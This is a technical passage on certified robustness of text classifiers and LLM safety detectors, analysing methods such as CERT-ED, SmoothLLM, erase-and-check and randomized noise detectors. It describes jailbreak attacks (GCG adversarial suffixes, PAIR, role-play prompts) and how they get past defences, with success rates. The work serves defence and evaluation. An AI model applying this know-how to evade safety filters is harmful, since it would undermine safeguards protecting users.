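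The CERT-ED proof shows that substitutions are the worst case, so the radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The paper also gives formulas for attackers with fewer options. With the same vote shares and p_del = 0.9, they give:

| What the attacker can do | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Insert, delete and substitute | 5 |
| Insert and delete | 6 |
| Delete only | 6 |
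| Insert only | 21 |

The radius for insertions is so large because every copy of the original is also a possible copy of the longer text that the classifier receives. The original therefore has no copies of its own that could all be classified the other way. The same classifier can have a radius of 21 against insertions and a radius of 5 against all edits on the same text.

Since the copies are a random sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, 95% in these experiments. It could be wrong if the sample happened to contain unusually many votes for the winner.

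### The noise level limits the radius

If the classifier gives every copy the same label, μ is 1, μ′ is 0 and the fraction in the formula is one half. No classifier can exceed that, so the deletion rate alone sets the largest budget the method can prove. The last two columns show the average number of words left after deletion in texts of mean length from AG-News and SatNews.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Words left of 38 | Words left of 385 |
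|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 8 | 77 |
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 38 |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 19 |

To prove robustness within k edits, a developer needs a deletion rate of at least 2^(−1/k), which is 96.6% for 20 edits. In a long text of n words, each copy keeps at most about 0.69 × n/k words on average. To prove robustness to edits in a tenth of the words, the model must therefore recognise the label from about seven words on average, whether the text has 200 words or 2,000.

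This can work for a satirical news article, where many passages point to the right label, but not for the shop's message "do not cancel my order". A budget of two word edits requires a deletion rate of at least 71%, so "not" survives in at most 29% of the copies. Most of the copies without "not" contain nothing that distinguishes the message from a real cancellation. A classifier trained to label them KEEP would mislabel real cancellations.

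### CERT-ED and RanMASK

RanMASK, an earlier method, replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. A masked copy has the same length as the original text, so two texts of different lengths can never produce the same copy. Because the proof relies on overlap between the two texts' possible copies, RanMASK's certificates cover only substitutions.

CERT-ED compares the two methods on the same base classifier, RoBERTa, at the best of three noise levels for each data set. Unprotected RoBERTa is the baseline. The table lists certified cardinality, the number of texts a certificate covers, as a base-10 logarithm.

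| Data set | Clean accuracy: baseline / RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median radius: RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median log cardinality: RanMASK / CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 94.84% / 93.91% / 93.33% | 2 / 2 | 12.25 / 12.65 |
| IMDB | 93.47% / 86.87% / 88.26% | 2 / 2 | 14.02 / 14.49 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 98.02% / 97.65% / 97.81% | 6 / 6 | 37.49 / 38.66 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.16% / 97.91% / 98.28% | 6 / 6 | 34.51 / 37.94 |
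| SatNews | 94.22% / 90.10% / 92.07% | 7 / 8 | 47.09 / 54.76 |

CERT-ED's median radius is larger only on SatNews, but its guarantee is broader at the same radius because it also covers insertions and deletions. On AG-News and IMDB, its certificates cover 2.5 to 3 times as many texts, about what one would expect from adding those operations at a radius of two. On LUN, they cover about 2,700 times as many, far more than the extra operations explain at a radius of six. The two methods' radii must therefore be distributed differently across the LUN articles, even though the medians are the same.

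On Spam-assassin and LUN, CERT-ED used a deletion rate of 90%, and its median certified radius of 6 is the largest possible at that rate. The deletion rate therefore limited the certificate for at least half of these texts, and a better classifier would not have helped. Raising the rate to 95% increased the median on LUN to 10 but lowered clean accuracy to 96.11%. On the short AG-News items, the same change left the median at 3 and lowered accuracy from 91.72% to 87.75%.

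IMDB is harder for both methods. Its reviews are about as long as the Spam-assassin emails, but the median radius is only 2. At a masking rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. The paper suggests that sentiment depends more on single words, such as "not".

A certificate also gives no guarantee for texts beyond its radius. CERT-ED with a 90% deletion rate labelled only 56.1% of AG-News items correctly under the word-replacement attack TextFooler, though that beat unprotected RoBERTa's 22.1%.

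CERT-ED excludes TextCRS from its comparison, a method that gives guarantees against limited word substitutions, insertions or deletions, one type at a time. According to the CERT-ED paper, these guarantees cover only part of the edit-distance set, and the radius at which they cover all of it is zero for any text longer than two words. Knowing which operations a certificate handles is therefore not enough to establish an edit-distance radius.

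### Adapting the deletion rate to the text

A fixed deletion rate will suit some texts badly. At 95%, an AG-News item shrinks to two words, while a SatNews article could lose even more and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on properties of the input. An edit can change those properties and therefore the rate, but the argument above assumes that the original and altered texts lose words at the same rate. *AdaptDel* extends the theory to variable rates so that the certificates remain valid.

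The reported median certified cardinality rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over the best earlier certificates. When a text has a few hundred words, allowing one more edit multiplies the number of texts in the set by several million. For an article of average SatNews length and a starting radius of eight, a factor of 10^30 therefore corresponds to four or five additional word edits. That is a large gain over a median radius of eight, but it is the best result, not a typical one.

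### Limiting what one edit can do

LipsLev, the certification method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs no random copies. It calculates a Lipschitz constant G, an upper bound on how much one character edit can change the classifier's margin (the right label's lead over a wrong label). The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, the predicted label stays the same under any two edits. With more than two labels, the method does this for each wrong label and keeps the smallest result.

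To find G, the authors calculate how much each layer of the network can magnify a change, then multiply the results. They first need a way to measure changes inside the network, where the text has become a sequence of numerical vectors. They use the ERP distance, which works like edit distance except that the cost of an edit varies. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and substituting one vector for another costs the distance between them. The layers contribute as follows:

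- The first layer turns each character into a vector. One edit can cost at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer slides a window of q positions along the sequence, applying one matrix of weights to each position in the window. A changed vector passes through every position once, so the layer magnifies the change by at most the sum of the sizes of its q matrices.
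- The last layer adds up the results over the whole text and scores the labels. Its factor is the size of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

This calculation uses only the weights, so the certificate for each text takes a single run of the model and holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that this takes four to seven orders of magnitude less time than earlier approaches. But multiplying the worst cases of every layer can make G much too high, because there may be no single edit that produces the worst case in all of them. The researchers therefore keep G at 1 during training, which pushes the network towards large margins relative to the effect of an edit.

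On AG-News, these certificates covered 38.80% of items at one edit and 13.93% at two. To get them, a developer must also use a small convolutional network that reads single characters, which is less accurate on unaltered news items than a large pretrained model such as RoBERTa.

Randomized deletion may do better than LipsLev on AG-News even for character edits. CERT-ED's median radius there is two words, and one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so at least half of the items keep their predicted label under any single character edit. Even if all of CERT-ED's errors (6.67% of items) were in that half, about 43% of items would be both correct and certified. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different test items. LipsLev is still faster and more certain, and CERT-ED at an 80% deletion rate can't prove robustness to two character edits, because they may amount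 to four word edits.

LipsLev doesn't yet work for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Its theorem covers convolutional classifiers, in which a changed vector affects only the few windows that contain it. In a transformer, each position draws on all the others, with weights that also depend on the text. One edit can therefore change the vectors at every position, and the total change can grow with the length of the prompt. Tokenizers add another difficulty because one character edit may replace several tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe their method can extend to more complex models, but a useful certificate for a transformer would need a finite bound on attention that is not too loose.

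### Filling a knapsack with noisy copies

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to label requests as safe or unsafe. They make noisy copies of a request by masking each token with probability β, or by replacing it with a random token. Another model repairs each copy before the detector judges it. The request's score is the share of copies the detector flags, and the system raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ.

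The certificate requires the lowest score that an altered request could have. The proof uses only the detector's score on the original request, so it has to cover the worst detector with that score. Chen and colleagues find this detector by solving a version of the knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity with items of different weights and values. Each item is one possible noisy copy. Its weight is the probability that the original request produces it, and its value is the probability that the altered request does. The capacity is the original's score. Filling the bag exactly, with as little total value as possible, gives the lowest score that the altered request could have. The solution is to pack the copies in increasing order of value per unit of weight.

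With masking, there are only two kinds of copy to pack. Suppose the attacker has substituted d tokens:

| Copies of the original request | Total weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the d tokens is visible | 1 − β^d | 0 |
| All d tokens are masked | β^d | 1 |

The altered request can't produce copies of the first kind, because they show tokens that it no longer contains. In the worst case, therefore, as much of the detector's score as possible comes from those copies. If β is 0.1 and d is 2, they have a total weight of 99%. A detector that flags 99.5% of the original's copies must also flag copies of the second kind with a total weight of at least 0.5%, so the altered request scores at least 0.5%. With three substituted tokens, the first kind has a weight of 99.9%, so all the flagged copies could be of that kind, and the guaranteed score is zero.

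A guaranteed score of 0.5% is useful only if the alarm threshold is that low. At β = 0.1, a radius of two tokens cannot be certified with a threshold above 1%, and majority voting with the same noise would certify no edits at all. The low threshold is why Chen and colleagues can use far less noise than CERT-ED. But it also means the detector must flag almost none of the copies of ordinary requests, so it is instructed to treat unclear copies as safe.

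The low threshold also means that the detector must test many noisy copies of each request in use. If an altered request scores 1%, the detector will miss it on 99% of single copies, and a 99% chance of at least one alarm requires about 460 copies. Chen and colleagues note that users don't have to repeat the certification, which takes a million copies. However, the guarantee still applies to the average over many copies, not to a single run.

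This is the best bound possible from the original's score alone. If the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, a copy can't be partly flagged, and a second version of the knapsack calculation gives a slightly better bound. Improving the bound further would require information about the detector itself, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change.

### What the GPT-4o figures cover

The paper's abstract says that the method certifies GPT-4o "against any possible attack", with an average of 2.02 substituted tokens or an average suffix length of 6.41. Both figures need qualification. The results for substitutions on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests, are:

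| Model used as the detector | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The first two columns give the average radius in tokens, and the last gives it in characters. GPT-4o's average of 2.02 is close to the keyword ceiling of 2.12, but some requests may not withstand two substitutions. The figure also doesn't cover insertions or deletions. "Any possible attack" means any method of choosing the substitutions, as long as their number stays within that request's radius.

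Two of the paper's tables report the figure of 6.41 for Llama 3-8B, with 25% of the tokens randomly replaced, although the abstract attributes it to GPT-4o. Neither table lists a suffix result with GPT-4o as the detector. In one of them, GPT-4o repairs the noisy copies before Llama 3-8B judges them, and the average certified suffix length is 1.28 tokens.

The average radius depends heavily on the repair model. The 6.41 came from a diffusion language model, which learns to reverse this kind of noise. With Vicuna or Llama 3 as the repair model, the average radius was zero for both substitutions and suffixes. The certificate applies to the whole system, including the noise, the repair model, the detector's instructions and the threshold, so replacing any of these requires certifying again.

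The certificate guarantees that if the detector flags a harmful request, it will still flag that request after a few substitutions. Neither figure measures GPT-4o's replies, and there is no guarantee for GPT-4o used as a chat model without this detector in front of it. The detector could also miss a harmful request that is worded differently from the start, because each certificate covers only the prompts near one request.

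### Longer suffixes

A guarantee against suffixes can reach further because the attacker can't touch the request itself. Chen and colleagues leave the opening tokens of the prompt intact and add noise only to the rest, so even heavy noise doesn't remove the word "bomb". The average certified length for Llama 3-8B rises with the noise level:

| Noise in the suffix | Masked tokens | Random tokens |
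|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 11.47 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

When the noise covers the whole prompt, more of it shrinks the radius. With masking, raising the noise from 10% to 25% lowered the average radius for substitutions from 1.82 to 1.44, because the noise hides the harmful keywords more often. At 100% the radius is zero, since every request looks the same.

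At 25% noise, the certified suffix length is well below the 20 tokens that Chen and colleagues used in their attacks. A developer could reach 20 by adding more noise, but the detector would then use less of what the user wrote after the opening words, and at 100% noise it would use none of it.

### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method, erase-and-check, which doesn't need voting or estimates. It removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a detector on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the detector flags any of them, it treats the original prompt as harmful.

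Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens to a harmful request. Removing those d tokens leaves the original request. If the detector flags that request on its own, the system also flags the version with the suffix, whatever the suffix contains. The share of harmful requests with a certificate therefore equals the share that the detector recognises without an attack, which can be close to 100%. If the system checks every shortened version, the suffix can be any length, and Chen and colleagues list the radius as infinite.

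Checking all suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the detector. Kumar and colleagues also consider tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, which takes far more runs because there are more than 10^11 ways to choose 20 tokens to erase from a 40-token prompt.

An infinite radius can be a defect, because adding words to a harmful request can make it harmless, and the system must still flag it. "How to make a bomb calorimeter" asks about a laboratory instrument that measures heat of combustion, but it begins with "how to make a bomb". A system that catches the shorter request therefore has to raise a false alarm on the longer one. A more accurate detector can't prevent this, since the false alarm follows from the proof. Limiting the number of erased tokens doesn't help much either, because one added word is enough to make a harmful request harmless.

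The method still suits a developer who wants to block every prompt that opens with a forbidden request, regardless of what follows. But if the developer wants the right label on each prompt, an infinite radius shows that the detector is not sensitive enough to the words at the end. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to very heavy noise, which turns their own method into erase-and-check for suffixes. They usually set the noise to 25% for this reason.

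### Synonyms and shortened prompts

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims for larger radii by making the noisy copies easier to understand. It covers only word substitutions. The method uses a language model to keep only the most important words of a prompt, then makes copies by replacing some of those words with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The table gives average certified radii in words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the model. SelfDenoise, an earlier method, uses a language model to fill in the masked words, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

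| Data set | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG-News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The new method also made its copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and lists of similar words instead of querying a language model.

These radii may not be guarantees for the prompt a user types, because all three methods in the table worked on shortened prompts. One substitution in the full prompt might change which words the language model marks as important, and so alter several words of the shortened prompt. A radius of three for the shortened prompt therefore doesn't establish a radius of three for the original.

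The proof also multiplies its bound on the effect an attack can have on the votes by a stability factor γ, between 0 and 1. The radius depends heavily on γ, but the paper's main text doesn't state the value used. Suppose the vote shares are again 0.95 and 0.05, and the method replaces 90% of the words in a long text. The radius is then 5 with γ = 1, the same as for randomized deletion at that rate, and 21 with γ = 0.5. A developer would need evidence that the chosen value holds for every altered prompt in the set, since an average over typical prompts doesn't rule out an exception.

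Replacing words with synonyms instead of masking them also weakens the masking proof. That proof requires the original and altered prompts to share copies in which the mask hides the attacker's word. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the two prompts may no longer share those copies. If an attacker changes "refund" to "invoice", for example, the copies may contain "bill", which the original prompt would not have produced.

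The average certified radius on GSM8K is 1.16, so at least some problems have a radius of one or more. Wang and colleagues define this radius over all substitutions, including those that change a number. If those certificates are valid, the model must give the same answer to these problems when "five apples" becomes "six apples", even when the right answer changes.

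## Budgets counted from the attack instead of the original prompt

The budget k_max counts edits from the original prompt, and a larger k_max makes a robustness claim stronger. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses k for the number of characters that have to change in an attack before it stops working. A small k in that sense favors the defender, because it means the attack is fragile.

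The two counts can differ greatly. A prompt with a 100-character suffix is 100 edits from the original request, but if changing any six characters of the suffix disables the attack, k is 6. SmoothLLM's guarantee for k = 6 then applies to this attack, even though the prompt is far outside the range of a claim of robustness within six edits of the request.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the incoming prompt, replaces a share q of the characters in each with random ones, and has the chat model answer every copy. A judge, such as a list of refusal phrases or another model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer, and otherwise a harmless one. It alters the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one.

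The idea came from tests of GCG, a gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes. GCG's suffixes made Vicuna comply with 98% of harmful requests and Llama 2 with 51%. Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce these rates to below 1%. Their appendix suggests they measured this with the full defence, including the vote, so the attack may have succeeded more often on single altered copies.

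### k-instability

Let G be a harmful request and S a suffix that jailbreaks the model, meaning that [G; S] gets a forbidden answer. S is k-unstable if, for every suffix S′ of the same length,

[G; S′] fails to jailbreak the model exactly when d_H(S, S′) ≥ k,

where d_H is the Hamming distance. The condition requires every suffix far from the attack to fail.

The assumption that a suffix is k-unstable is very unlikely to be literally true. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of the same length for one request, and they differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. But SmoothLLM only makes random changes, which are unlikely to produce another working suffix. Its guarantee therefore needs only the weaker condition that random changes to k or more characters stop the attack.

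### From altered characters to a vote

Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters M = ⌊qm⌋ characters at random positions. The number that fall in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing M balls from a bag of m balls when m_S of them are marked:

Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

If the suffix is k-unstable, a copy gets a harmless answer when at least k of its suffix characters change. The probability of this, α, is Pr[X ≥ k]. Robey and colleagues also account for the 1% chance that a random character from their 100-character alphabet matches the one it replaces.

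Their printed formula has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i). In the example below with k = 6, this error lowers α from 0.978 to less than 0.00001.

Since SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if at least half the answers are harmless, so the defence success probability is

DSP = Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^{N−t}

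The table applies these formulas to a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 altered characters and 10 copies. It leaves out the 1% chance of a matching character.

| k | One copy gets a harmless answer (α) | The vote succeeds (DSP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.998% | over 99.999% |
| 6 | 97.8% | over 99.999% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 80.3% |
| 14 | 6.4% | 0.02% |

On average, 10 of the 24 altered characters fall in the suffix, so the guarantee is strong when k is well below 10 and breaks down when k is well above it. Adding copies to the vote helps if α is well above one half, but eventually makes the result worse if α is below one half.

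A developer can compensate for a larger k by altering more characters, but this also damages ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% without the defence to 62.1% with 5% of the characters replaced and 10 copies.

### Attack success declines gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks stop working after k changes. They used GCG and PAIR to attack the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 500 harmful requests. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another complies, so its prompts are fluent text. They then changed different numbers of characters in the prompts, either at scattered positions or in one continuous patch, and measured how often the attacks still worked.

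Success declined roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, they fitted the curve

attack success after k changes = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 15.1% after two changes, 7.8% after four and 4.4% after six, with a floor of 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that an attack depends on a few critical characters and that each change has a fixed chance of hitting one. If so, the exponent of 0.376 means that chance is about 31%.

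The gradual decline is better evidence against k-instability than the floor, which judge errors could partly explain. Robey and colleagues found that Llama 2 sometimes answered a heavily altered prompt by saying the prompt made no sense. Their judge counted these answers as jailbreaks because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor varies with how the judge handles each model's answers.

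The k-unstable assumption makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that every attack fails after k changes. It is therefore too optimistic, although it has been described as "overly conservative".

### Allowing for exceptions

Their replacement lets some altered suffixes succeed. A suffix S is (k, ε)-unstable if, among randomly altered copies with at least k changed suffix characters, the probability of a jailbreak is at most ε. The probability that a single copy gets a harmless answer then has a lower bound:

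α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k]

The bound treats every copy with fewer than k changes as a jailbreak. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give a tighter version that uses the fitted curve to estimate how often those copies are jailbreaks. The vote works as before, and setting ε to zero recovers the original guarantee, apart from the small correction for matching characters.

In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed against GCG at least 95% of the time and sets ε = 0.05. It needs the smallest k at which the fitted attack success is no more than 5%:

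0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ 5.49, which rounds up to 6.

The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and SmoothLLM alters 24, as in the table above. At least six of the altered characters fall in the suffix with probability 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α ≥ 0.929, or about 0.93, and the vote does the rest:

| Copies | Guaranteed defence success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
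| 3 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Two copies are enough for 95%, because SmoothLLM treats a tie as harmless. Three would be enough if the organisation required a strict majority. Kumarappan and Mehrotra give N = 10 as the required setting, which meets the target but uses five times as many model runs as their formula requires.

Some details of the example are inconsistent. The graph of defence success uses k = 8 instead of 6, which lowers the bound on α to 0.82, but two copies still reach 96.8%. The text also cites a flow diagram as the source of the fitted curve, and elsewhere attributes a curve for patches to a graph labelled as scattered changes.

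The labels matter because the patch curve, 0.1650e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427, falls to 5% only at k = 28. SmoothLLM alters 24 characters here, so k = 28 would give no guarantee. The example probably uses the right curve, since, according to the appendix, attack success falls faster with scattered changes than with patches.

A simpler problem with patches is that, with these lengths, 117 of the 217 possible patches miss the suffix entirely. If only changes to the suffix counted, α would be below one half for any k, and voting could not produce a useful guarantee. The paper's appendix miscounts the patches that partly overlap the suffix, because it includes patches that run past the end of the prompt.

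### What the fitted average hides

The fitted curve starts at 30.5% with no changes, which suggests that most of the suffixes didn't work even before they were perturbed. Robey and colleagues measured 51% for GCG on Llama 2. But the guarantee is for a suffix that does work. If the 4.4% success rate after six changes comes entirely from the 30.5%, about 14% of the working attacks survived. With ε = 0.14 instead of 0.05, three copies would guarantee only about 93% and ten would still guarantee about 99.8%, so the extra copies would be a sensible margin.

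More copies would not help if some suffixes are much more resistant to random changes than others. Suppose 14% of the working suffixes survive every random change and the other 86% always fail after six changes. The average survival rate after six changes is still 14%, but attacks using the resistant suffixes succeed however many copies SmoothLLM makes. The guarantee applies only if ε holds for the particular suffix used in the attack, and a curve averaged over hundreds of requests can't establish that. A developer would need to alter each suffix many times and report how survival rates vary between suffixes.

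The floor also limits how small ε can be. On this curve, no k gives an ε of 1%, because attack success never falls below 1.3%.

### Other attacks and newer models

The constants apply to particular attacks on two small models from 2023, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that a developer would have to refit them for each new threat. Even in their tests, PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a similar difference on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 56% to 5% but PAIR's only from 88% to 39%.

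An attacker who knows about the defence could also look for suffixes that survive random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the altered copies. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, using a stand-in for SmoothLLM that altered tokens instead of characters, and found the attack no stronger than ordinary GCG. This result is weak reassurance, because the white-box search by Chen and colleagues later got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of requests.

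Some attacks have no fragile suffix. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, with six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The whole text of each prompt is the attack, and a few wrong letters don't change the request. k is therefore likely to exceed the number of characters that SmoothLLM alters, which would make the guarantee vacuous.

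When SmoothLLM altered 10% of the characters in each of 10 copies of a prompt, attacks succeeded 15.17% of the time on average, compared with 13.33% without the defence. Four of the models had refused every prompt without it, so most of the evidence comes from the other two. Success rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random characters weakened Phi-4's tendency to refuse. The increase on Phi-4 had a p-value of about 0.03, but they made 30 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so it could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that SmoothLLM gives little protection against these prompts than that it makes models less safe.

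## Reading and reporting a robustness claim

A claim such as "92% robust within edit distance 5" sounds precise, but a reader can't judge it without answers to six questions:

1. Is one edit a character, a token or a word, and which operations count?
2. Where can the edits fall, and what other constraints apply?
3. How long are the test prompts?
4. What counts as correct behaviour, and 92% of what?
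5. Does the figure come from a proof, an exhaustive check, an attack or random sampling? If it comes from an attack, how hard did the attack search?
6. Why is the budget five?

Suppose an online marketplace wants a filter for scam listings, and three suppliers make exactly this claim. The marketplace sends them the questions and gets these (fictional) answers:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
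|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | insert, delete or replace a word | replace a character | insert, delete or replace a token |
| Positions | anywhere | anywhere | anywhere |
| Test listings | 1,000 scams of 200 to 400 words | 1,000 scams of 200 to 400 words | 920 honest listings and 80 scams, 5 to 400 words |
| Correct behaviour | flags the scam | flags the scam | keeps the right label |
| Correct before any edits | 98% | 90% | 92% |
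| 92% of what | all 1,000 scams | the 900 scams it flagged before any edits | all 1,000 listings |
| Honest listings flagged | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Evidence | certificates | an attack with a 10-minute limit | a proof |
| Reason for five | people relabelled altered listings before the test | an earlier paper used five | the proof works for any budget |

Supplier A's claim is strong. The supplier has certificates for 920 of the 1,000 scams, and each covers every combination of up to five word edits. If the certificates hold with 95% confidence, as in *CERT-ED*, up to 50 of the 1,000 listings could have a wrong certificate on average, so the guaranteed share might be only 87%. At 99.9% confidence, at most one listing on average would have a wrong certificate. The low rate of false alarms also matters because it shows that the filter doesn't just flag everything.

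Supplier B's claim is weak. The filter missed 100 scams before anyone edited them, and 92% of the other 900 is 828, so robust accuracy is at most 82.8%. If 300 of those 828 survived only because the attack ran out of time, then only 528 listings withstood a complete search. The claim also leaves out insertions, so it doesn't cover a scammer who writes "pay ment".

Supplier C's filter is useless because it never flags anything, so the robustness claim is empty even though the proof is valid. The filter is right about the 920 honest listings, and no edit can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is 92% at every budget. The marketplace could also have spotted this from a graph of robust accuracy against edit budget, which would be a flat line.

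Unfinished searches affect published results too. *CERT-ED* counted an attack as a failure if it ran for ten minutes without success. On the long SatNews articles, every run of Clare, an attack that can insert words as well as replace them, timed out against both smoothed classifiers. Their reported robust accuracies against Clare, 93.2% and 91.2%, are therefore just their accuracies on unaltered articles.

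A time limit on an attack can also favour a slow model, because the attack makes fewer queries before time runs out. On AG-News, RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy under the Clare attack and CERT-ED kept 67.9%. But CERT-ED runs about three times as fast, and Clare made an average of 8,891 queries per item against it, compared with 4,253 against RanMASK. Allowing the same number of queries against each model would make the comparison fairer.

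Supplier A could state its full result like this: "For 92% of 1,000 scam listings of 200 to 400 words, we certify that the filter flags the listing after any combination of up to five word insertions, deletions or substitutions. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Without edits, the filter flags 98% of scams and 1% of honest listings. We fixed the budget before testing, after asking people to relabel altered listings."

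### When two curves cross

Even a complete claim can mislead if it gives only one edit budget. The table shows the robust accuracy of two hypothetical models, P and Q, with the figures assumed to be exact.

| Edits allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 90% | 84% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Model Q | 88% | 85% | 81% | 76% | 70% | 63% |

P is better up to two edits, and Q is better from three. This could happen if P relies on a few telltale words, which an attacker can replace with three edits, while Q uses weaker signs throughout the text. A reader would choose P from a report at k_max = 2 but Q from one at k_max = 5, where Q leads by 48 points.

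Certified accuracy curves for real text classifiers cross in the same way. On the LUN news articles, CERT-ED is more accurate on unaltered texts with a deletion rate of 90% than with 95%. But at seven word edits, it certifies no articles with the 90% rate, while with the 95% rate it still correctly classifies and certifies at least 46% of them. These curves are lower bounds, so the true robust accuracies might not cross.

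The choice between P and Q also depends on how often attackers appear. If they supply a share a of the prompts and always find a five-edit failure when one exists, P's overall accuracy is 95(1 − a) + 15a and Q's is 88(1 − a) + 63a, so Q is better once a exceeds 12.7%. That threshold rises to 30.4% if attackers are limited to three edits, and P is always better if they are limited to two. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a similar comparison for image classifiers, in which one defence is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

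The best evidence on how much the budget affects rankings comes from images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined 30 classifiers trained to resist attacks and ranked them at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved at least five places under one of the distances tested. On ImageNet, which has larger images, all ten moved at least two places under another distance.

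Some of these changes in rank may mean little, because four of the ImageNet classifiers scored within 2.6 percentage points of each other at the standard budget, on only 1,000 images, so a small change could reorder them. Changing the distance measure had a clearer effect. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first when the budget limited the change to each pixel ranked 13th when it limited the number of changes, which is the closest equivalent of Hamming distance.

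Rankings of text classifiers can change too, because two models may lose accuracy at different rates as the edit budget grows. It is unknown how much the rankings would change.

### Reporting the smallest number of edits

A tester can avoid choosing one budget by recording, for each prompt, the smallest number of edits that made the model fail. Suppose the results for ten prompts are

0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, and no failure found within 10.

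The 0 marks a prompt that the model got wrong without any edits. Robust accuracy at k is the share of prompts whose number is greater than k, so it is 90% at zero edits, 70% at one, 60% at two, 40% at three and 30% at both four and five. Readers can get the figure for a different budget from the same list.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, distinguish attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a failure from attacks that look for any failure within a fixed budget. They warn that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the budget, so an attack that does well at one budget can do badly at another. Their experiments are on images. For text, the curve of success rate against edit budget changes in steps, because edits come in whole numbers.

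Charmer suits this kind of reporting because it adds one edit per round and stops at the first failure. An attack that makes many changes at once may include unnecessary ones, so the tester can try undoing the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the model still fails.

An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest number of edits needed to break the model, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a prompt has a certified radius of 1 and an attack breaks the model with three edits, the minimum is two or three. Reporting both the certified radius and the attack's edit count for each prompt shows the range in which the minimum lies.

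Running several attacks and keeping the smallest number for each prompt tightens the estimate. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Because more searching can only lower a curve, they save time by rejecting a new model if a quick search already puts its curve below an established model's curve from a thorough search. This isn't conclusive, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack could lower it. The rejection would be certain only if the new model's curve fell below the established model's certified curve.

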